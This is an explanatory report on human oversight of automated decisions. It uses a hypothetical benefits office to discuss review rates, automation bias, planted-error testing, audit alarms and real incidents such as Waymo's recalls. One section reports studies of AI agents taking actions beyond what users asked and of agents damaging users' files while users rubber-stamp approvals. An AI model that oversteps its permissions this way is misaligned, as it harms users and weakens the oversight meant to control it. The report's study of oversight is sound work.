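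A second reviewer also checks the first. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, neither person knows what the other decided, which prevents one from influencing the other.

The office assumes in its estimate that second reviewers will catch half of the errors the first reviewers missed. That assumption is more plausible if the second reviewer can't see the first one's conclusion. But parallel review creates disagreements, which the office needs a third person to settle.

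An auditor may also need oversight. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposal EDPS presents, assumes that any overseer may be mistaken or biased. He recommends six safeguards: organisations should justify their use of the system, overseers should serve limited terms, several people should share decisions, each body should have a narrow remit, people should be able to go to court, and organisations should publish how their oversight works and any test results.

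With these safeguards, nobody has to be the final, perfectly reliable overseer, because several groups can expose one another's mistakes. Some of those groups must be outside the office's control. Courts and appeals provide an external check only on disputed refusals, so the external auditor, rather than the office, should choose which undisputed refusals to examine.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

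Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after other safeguards. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

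The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
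- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate.

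Sterz and colleagues find that the Act's list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but includes little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision specifies how much oversight is enough to be effective, so courts will probably have to decide.

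They also point out that Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This is a serious gap for the benefits office. "Refused: income above the threshold" is easy to interpret and follows correctly from the income on record, but a reviewer can discover that the system misread the payslip only by looking at the payslip.

The provider may lack information that overseers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose AI model. They turned the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers, including which tools help overseers interpret an output. A provider may be unable to answer some of these because the model's developer doesn't have to give its most detailed documentation to anyone but the authorities. Before buying a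 system that relies on another company's model, the benefits office should ask the supplier what it can explain.

### Interpretability and responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that making a system easier for people to interpret can make responsibility harder to attribute. They borrow an idea from computability theory, in which an abstract machine can pause and put a question to an "oracle". They treat the person as the oracle and distinguish three arrangements by the influence of the person's answers:

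- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the machine but can't otherwise affect the result. A route planner offers one route, which the driver accepts or rejects.
- In an endpoint action, the machine asks one meaningful question at the end, and the answer is the result. The driver chooses from several routes.
- In an involved interaction, the machine asks several questions and uses the answers as it continues. The driver helps decide on the timing, the stops and the type of road.

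Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so an interaction with many exchanges divides one opaque process into several smaller ones. Chiodo and colleagues favour such interactions because they give people more chances to notice and prevent harm. However, every exchange also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused the result, a trade-off they call unavoidable.

A system error and a human error could easily combine to cause a wrongful refusal at a benefits office. Suppose an applicant earns €1,400 a month and the threshold is €1,500. The system misreads her payslip and records €50 too much. It then asks a caseworker whether an €80 travel refund counts as income, and the caseworker wrongly answers yes. The recorded income is now €1,530, so the system refuses her. Either mistake alone would have left her below the threshold. The office can see every step in its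 records, but it can't attribute the refusal to just one of the mistakes.

The argument is persuasive about causes but weaker about responsibility. The less interpretable arrangement makes it easier to find someone to blame, but that person may not be responsible. If a caseworker had approved a refusal with no explanation, it would be easy to name who approved it. But on Sterz and colleagues' account, people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, and a caseworker who could not have known that the income figure was wrong lacked sufficient knowledge.

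Chiodo and colleagues recognise the danger that a human overseer will be blamed for the failures of a wider system. They write that after the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee at the wheel, despite allegations about the company's technology and its poor safety culture. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the impact and protect the rest of the system, as the front of a car does.

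An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers notice when their role is only nominal. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible they are.

The trade-off also matters less if the organisation assigns responsibility in advance. The director of benefits has already accepted the risk by name, so the office can answer to the applicant for the whole mistake without first working out who contributed what. Courts have also sometimes assigned liability without identifying a single cause. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could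 establish which exposure had caused the illness, so the courts divided liability in proportion to the exposure each employer was responsible for.

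## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

The benefits office assumes that its first reviewers will catch 60% of wrongful refusals and that its second reviewers will catch half of the rest, but it has not tested either figure on live cases. In three experiments from 2026, people who checked a machine's work stopped between 14% and 60% of the errors or unwanted actions they were shown.

### Vigilance and automation bias

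In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), detection gets worse as the watch goes on and as the signal becomes rarer.

Later researchers found automation bias in people who worked with automated aids. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that result. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a caseworker skips a check because the system did not mark a payslip as irregular. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker upholds a refusal although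 the payslip in the file shows that the applicant qualifies. Automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others require that people be able to override the machine's advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and so detained more people.

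Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. A caseworker can check a payslip, so the office has some reason to expect better results. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But Green's main recommendation suits the office well: before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and win public approval.

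### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

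The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it override the AI in the wrong places.

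Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, the close match with the earlier result makes a serious error less likely.

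These averages are not enough to decide whether the office should have reviewers, because accuracy usually counts every mistake equally, while the office's limit covers only wrongful refusals. A reviewer who overturned many correct refusals along with the wrongful ones would lower overall accuracy but still help the office meet its limit, though this would cost money.

In the European Commission experiment that EDPS cites, overseers were no more inclined to follow a fair AI than an unfair one. The experiment also measured how much a discriminatory AI changed their choices. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each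 pair. A third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals somewhat favoured women when they had no AI, but favoured men when the discriminatory AI advised them, despite the warning. Yet they did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and her colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They were reluctant to follow even good advice, but still absorbed some of the bias in bad advice. They had no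 document to check recommendations against, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override them.

### Where people improve the results

The best evidence in favour of combining people and algorithms comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm helped some workers decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Workers who had the algorithm investigated more of the children at greater risk, but did not mechanically follow its predictions.

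The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it shows that an algorithm can help workers. It did not test whether workers also improve on the algorithm, but a calculation by Grimon and Mills suggests that the two together would do better than the algorithm alone.

Some overseers are also much better than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. An average over all judges would not show this. The office could look for similarly skilled caseworkers and give them the hardest files.

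A caseworker is most likely to improve on the system's decisions when she has information the system lacks. For example, she can call an employer to ask why one month's pay was so high. If she sees only the system's summary, she can add very little.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out tasks such as writing software or booking travel, and many ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of the company's coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve.

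Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

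Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but it does not explain why they got worse as the session went on.

People without a software background did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which carries little risk, but only a fifth let it announce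 publicly that they were travelling.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. This group had fewer requests to review than the first group but was less strict about them, so reducing the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful.

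Some users give up on approving actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear; it might show a command to run a script but not what the script would delete.

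### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The office plans for 200 wrongful refusals among 40,000, so at most one refusal in 200 is wrong. If a first review takes ten minutes, 800 refusals a week take 133 hours, or about four full-time reviewers. Each reads about 200 files a week and can expect one to contain a mistake. Upholding the refusal is correct in all the others.

People searching for something rare tend to miss it, even when they would easily recognise it if it were common, which is called the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When the students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Training does not remove the effect, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues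 found in newly trained airport screeners in 2013.

Boredom is only part of the reason. People also demand stronger evidence before calling a case abnormal when nearly every case is normal. This reduces the total number of mistakes, which is sensible if missed cases and false alarms are equally bad. It is a poor policy for the office, where someone may lose their home because of a wrongful refusal, while an unnecessary second look takes a few minutes. The office's errors are also 20 times rarer than the cancerous cells were.

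Adding reviewers can make detection worse if they decide by majority. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of catching an error, and they judge independently, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. When *p* is 49%, for example, the majority catches 48.5% of errors. The office avoids this problem because either of its reviewers alone can overturn a refusal. But if both expect refusals to be correct, both will tend to uphold the same doubtful ones.

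### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so the office can't simply borrow a catch rate from one of them. It can measure its own by planting errors, as airports do with fictional threats on X-ray screens. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and then introducing one known change. At the office, this could work as follows:

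1. A senior caseworker selects old files for which the office is certain of the right decision, including real wrongful refusals that came to light on appeal.
2. She changes the names and, where necessary, plants one error, such as a misread income. The payslip itself stays correct.
3. She mixes these files with the week's real refusals, so that reviewers cannot tell them apart. She adds some correct refusals from old files too.
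4. She records which refusals the reviewers overturn, and removes all the test files before any letters go out.

Suppose reviewers overturn 60 of 100 planted wrongful refusals. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, and a slightly more exact formula gives 50% to 69%. The result is therefore compatible with a first review that leaves anywhere from 62 to 100 of the 200 wrongful refusals standing. The office would need about 370 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five points either way.

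The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends on how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings to be wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, but 55% of the largest and only 29% of the smallest. If the office plants only large errors, it will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, so they often noticed a problem without acting on it. The office should therefore count a wrongful refusal as caught only if the reviewer overturns it.

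The same experts also raised false alarms, objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. If caseworkers did the same, they would overturn about 3,980 correct refusals a year to catch 120 wrong ones. Managers would soon press them to overturn fewer refusals, and they would then catch fewer real errors.

Testing reviewers with planted errors also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert. If the office plants ten errors a week for ten weeks, reviewers meet 14 errors among 810 files each week, about one in 58 instead of one in 200. If this does make them more alert, the measured catch rate is reliable only while the office keeps planting errors.

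### When the second reviewer misses the same errors

If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, the second would catch 48 of the 80 that the first had missed, leaving 32. The office assumed the second would catch only 40, which would leave 40, exactly its limit. But the errors that the first reviewer misses are likely to be harder to catch. If the second reviewer catches a quarter of them, or 20, then 60 remain.

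| First review catches | Errors left after it | Left if the second review catches half | Left if the second review catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 60% | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 69% | 62 | 31 | 47 |

With a second review this weak, the office exceeds its limit even if the first review is as good as the test results allow. The office needs to find out how the second reviewers do on files the first reviewers got wrong, because a better estimate of the first reviewers' catch rate would not help.

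Staff can test the second reviewers by giving them the 40 planted errors that the first reviewers missed. If they catch ten, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 14% to 40%. The test is small, but that result would be enough to reject the assumption that they catch half. Staff should then look at the 30 errors that both reviewers missed. If most involve, say, payslips that cover five weeks instead of four, adding a line to a checklist may help more than adding a third reviewer.

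### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known recent evidence for Bainbridge's warning about lost skills comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

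The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used such a tool. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the tool and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found more while they used the tool, but showed no lasting gain or loss.

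The Norwegian trial used a different measure and included few doctors, so it does not refute the Polish study. Together, the two studies suggest that a rapid loss of skill is possible but far from certain. Neither covers the office's situation after five or ten years, when some reviewers may never have decided an ordinary application. Those reviewers would never have learned the skill, so the office would have to teach it to them.

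### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Giving reviewers feedback on known errors has some of the most direct support. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Users judged unlabelled cells, a fifth of them cancerous, mixed with cells whose answer was known, and got immediate feedback on the known ones. When half of the known cells were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled set than when a fifth were, but they raised more false alarms. The office could give each reviewer ten practice files a week, half of them wrongly refused, and reveal the answer after each. At ten minutes a file, this would take each reviewer 100 minutes a week.

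A caseworker could work out the applicant's income from the payslips before seeing the system's figure, and a program could then compare the two. She would have an ordinary task on every file instead of watching for a rare mistake, and would miss an error only if she made a similar one herself. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) uses the same principle in AI-assisted research by placing human checks before the results are visible. But the paper does not measure how the people making these checks behave, so the case for this method rests mainly on reasoning. The method is also expensive, because the office would need about eight reviewers instead of four if the work took 20 minutes a file.

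Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers the AI's confidence or an explanation helps them. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. A confidence score also won't help reviewers catch an error the system makes with high confidence, such as reading one good month as steady income.

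Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, which is a reason to limit how long anyone reviews without a break. It does not show that rotating reviewers to a different task restores their attention. The office could easily find out by comparing catch rates for planted errors early and late in a shift.

**Fewer but harder cases.** When reviewers concentrate on risky files, a larger share of the files they check contain errors. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of its requests to take single actions. This suggests that they examine larger decisions more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews for the main US food benefit in which 80% of the flagged cases contain real errors. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of those errors and does not test this.

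This remedy may not be enough for the office. Suppose 2,000 of its refusals each year involve irregular payslips, and these contain 150 of the 200 errors. Reviewers could spend an hour on each of these files, and would find a mistake in about one in 13. But the other 38,000 refusals would still contain 50 errors. If nobody reviewed those refusals, the office would exceed its limit of 40 errors even if reviewers caught all 150 in the irregular payslip files.

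**Practice without the system.** Deciding some new applications from start to finish without the system would keep up the skills caseworkers need as reviewers, and would help if the system had to stop. The colonoscopy studies disagree about how quickly skill fades, so they don't establish how much practice is enough. The office can still justify a few cases a week, because somebody has to decide them anyway and the caseworkers' answers provide a check on the system.

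### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error may take the blame because her name is on the file, becoming a "moral crumple zone" like the employee at the wheel in the Uber crash. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this by moving responsibility from the leaders who choose and design a system to frontline staff with much less power.

People may not realise when they have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates this illusion of control. In Yan's experiment, participants reported a high degree of control under every arrangement, including the one in which they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less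 likely to stay aware enough to take over. They still generally accepted responsibility for the car.

Suppose an office's managers give a caseworker ten minutes per file and 200 files a week, one of which contains a mistake. Suppose also that tests with planted errors have already shown that reviewers miss 40% of wrongful refusals under these conditions. If the caseworker upholds a wrongful refusal and the applicant loses her flat, the office had expected and accepted such a mistake, even though the director could point out that a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision checked the file.

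The results of tests with planted errors can protect reviewers as well as applicants if the office records them in the risk acceptance the director signs. The office can also use them to identify a reviewer who upholds every decision without opening the file, because she would catch almost none of the planted errors while her colleagues caught 60%. If all the reviewers do badly, the fault probably lies in the time, information or number of files they are given, which the director can change.

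## Monitoring the system and stopping it in time

The benefits office plans for 200 wrongful refusals a year before its reviewers correct any. That is 0.1% of its decisions, or four a week. If a faulty software update raises the rate to 1%, the AI system wrongly refuses 40 people a week. If the two reviews together still catch 80% of these errors, eight a week go uncorrected, and the office reaches its yearly limit of 40 in five weeks.

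Staff need to notice a fault like this within days. They also need a way to limit the harm before they understand the cause.

### Signals and how they mislead

Staff can monitor the system's inputs and outputs, how often reviewers overturn its decisions, who complains, and what eventually happens to applicants. The faulty update would affect these signals very differently. The figures below assume that one refused applicant in ten appeals and that an appeal takes eight weeks.

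| Signal | Effect of the faulty update | How the signal can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of irregular payslips | None, because applicants send the same documents | Inputs can change harmlessly, and a fault can appear when they have not changed |
| Outputs, such as the number of refusals | About 836 a week instead of 800 | In about one week in three, chance alone moves the number by 25 or more |
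| Overrides of wrongful refusals | About 32 a week instead of three | Few overrides may mean good decisions or inattentive reviewers |
| Complaints and appeals | Less than one extra appeal a week, on top of the usual 80 | Many people never complain, and a newspaper article can prompt complaints when nothing has changed |
| Outcomes, such as successful appeals | None for about eight weeks | The office learns the outcome only for people who appeal |

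Overrides are the fastest of these signals because reviewers read every refusal. But the number of overrides depends on the reviewers as well as the system. In a normal week, they overturn about three of the four wrongful refusals. If they became so inattentive that they caught only 8% of errors, they would overturn about three of the 40 wrongful refusals that the faulty update causes, and the weekly count would look normal. Tests with planted errors would distinguish the two situations.

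Reviewers also overturn some correct refusals. If they overturned 10% of these, they would make about 80 mistaken overrides a week, which would partly hide a rise from three to 32. A senior caseworker should therefore confirm overrides before anyone counts them.

### Setting an alarm

A random audit can catch wrongful refusals even when reviewers miss them and applicants don't complain. Each week, the office draws 500 of the system's decisions at random, before reviewers have changed any of them, and raises an alarm if senior caseworkers find three or more wrongful refusals. About 400 of the 500 will be approvals, so the caseworkers have to read only the 100 or so refusals, which takes about 50 hours a week at half an hour each.

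If each decision has a chance p of being a wrongful refusal, the chance of finding exactly k of them in the sample is:

C(500, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions from 500. At an error rate of 1%, the chances of finding none, one or two wrongful refusals are 0.66%, 3.32% and 8.36%. These add up to 12.3%, so the alarm goes off in the first week with a probability of 87.7%. At the normal rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives a false alarm in 1.4% of weeks, or about one every 70 weeks.

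The office can change the threshold, the sample or both:

| Decisions audited a week | Errors that raise an alarm | False alarm in a normal week (0.1%) | Alarm in the first week at 0.3% | Alarm in the first week at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 2.6% | 17.3% | 71.4% |
| 500 | 2 | 9.0% | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 500 | 3 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 87.7% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 97.1% |

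With a threshold of two, the office would have four or five false alarms a year, and staff might stop taking them seriously. With a threshold of four, it would have about one a decade, but would miss a quarter of faulty updates in their first week. Doubling the sample and setting the threshold at five improves on the original alarm for large faults, but takes another 50 hours a week.

A less laborious improvement is to audit in two stages. If the first 500 decisions contain two or more wrongful refusals, the caseworkers check another 500, and they raise the alarm only if the two samples together contain at least four. The false alarm rate stays at 1.4%, but the chance of catching the faulty update in its first week rises to 95.6%. In normal conditions, they need the second sample in only 9% of weeks.

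All these alarms are much worse at detecting smaller changes. An error rate of 0.3% would leave 120 wrongful refusals uncorrected in a year, three times the limit, but the original weekly alarm would take about five weeks on average to go off. Adding up the results over four weeks helps a little. An alarm set at six errors in 2,000 decisions is about as likely as the weekly alarm to detect the change within four weeks (55% against 57%), and it produces less than a third as many false alarms.

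These figures assume that the caseworkers recognise every wrongful refusal they read. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of detecting the faulty update in the first week falls from 87.7% to about 76%.

Even a prompt alarm may come after the letters have gone out. The office planned for exactly 40 uncorrected errors a year, so one week at the higher rate would raise the total to about 47. The office could hold each week's letters until the audit is complete, or reread that week's 800 refusals after an alarm and correct the wrong ones.

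### Drift and late outcomes

An update changes the system suddenly, but performance can also change over time while the software stays the same, because the system's inputs, use or surroundings have changed. Staff can look for this change, called drift, by comparing recent applications with those from a reference period, usually the one in which they tested the system.

Suppose 5% of applications, or 200 a week, include irregular payslips. The weekly number will usually vary by chance between about 172 and 228. The office's risk acceptance becomes void at 7%, or 280 a week, so a week at that level would almost certainly reflect a real change.

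The reference period has to stay fixed. If the share rises by 0.3 percentage points a month and staff compare each month with the one before, no single rise will stand out from chance variation, but after a year the share will have reached 8.6%.

Some drift leaves the inputs unchanged. If parliament raises the income threshold from €1,500 to €1,600 a month and nobody updates the system, the applications will look the same and the system will still refuse about 20% of them. But it will wrongly refuse everyone who earns between the two amounts. To find these errors, staff have to check decisions against the current rules, as they do in the weekly audit.

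Appeals also reveal errors, but too slowly for the office's limit. If eight wrongful refusals a week get through and an appeal takes eight weeks, 64 people will have received wrong letters before the first decision arrives. A chart of successful appeals by week of refusal will also show fewer in recent weeks, even if the system has not improved, because the latest appeals are still undecided. Staff can avoid this by comparing each week's refusals after the same length of time, for example by the share that people appeal within a fortnight.

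The people who appeal may also differ from those who don't. If people with irregular hours find it harder to take time off for a hearing, they will appeal less often, and the office may conclude that the system treats them well. The random audit includes them whether or not they appeal.

### Narrowing the scope

When staff find a fault, they can often stop using the system for the affected cases, such as irregular payslips, and keep using it for the rest. This works only if they know which cases the fault affects.

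Waymo, whose driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, narrowed its service in this way several times in 2026. On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April.

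Freeway construction zones were a harder problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of the spring incidents. Rivers (2026) describes the recall documents for the autumn in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo's safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the cars responded better to closures |
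| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | The committee restricted freeway driving the next day; Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars had eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide |

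Waymo detected the May incidents within a day. The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a company that monitored only crashes would have missed them. Waymo had difficulty telling whether its corrections had worked. The November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). But three cars entered such lanes three days later.

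Three days without an incident would have been weak evidence anyway. Waymo had recorded eight incidents in 37 days. If they occurred independently and at a steady rate, there was about a 50% chance of going three days without one even if the update had done nothing. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident, at the same freeway mileage, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. It would have needed longer in practice, because several cars often make the same mistake on the same night.

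California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to intervene to keep Waymo's cars off the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that its order will stand until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

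Waymo's pause on freeway operations left most of its service running. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, and it can gather evidence on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes has no permanent remedy yet, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo completed the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

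An earlier correction is also in doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after that. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed.

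People outside the company can sometimes narrow a system's scope too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state rules that require driverless vehicles to leave and stay out of any area that officials close to them during an emergency.

### Automatic cut-offs and rollback

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had minutes to decide how to respond, compared with Waymo's days. On 1 August 2012, Knight's program for sending customers' orders to stock exchanges malfunctioned and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

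A few days earlier, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the program's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once activated this old code. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signaled when an order was complete, without retesting the old code. When customers' orders activated that code, the server kept buying and selling even after the orders were complete.

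Staff could have noticed the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the program and an error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw unusually large holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty program, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there as well. Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

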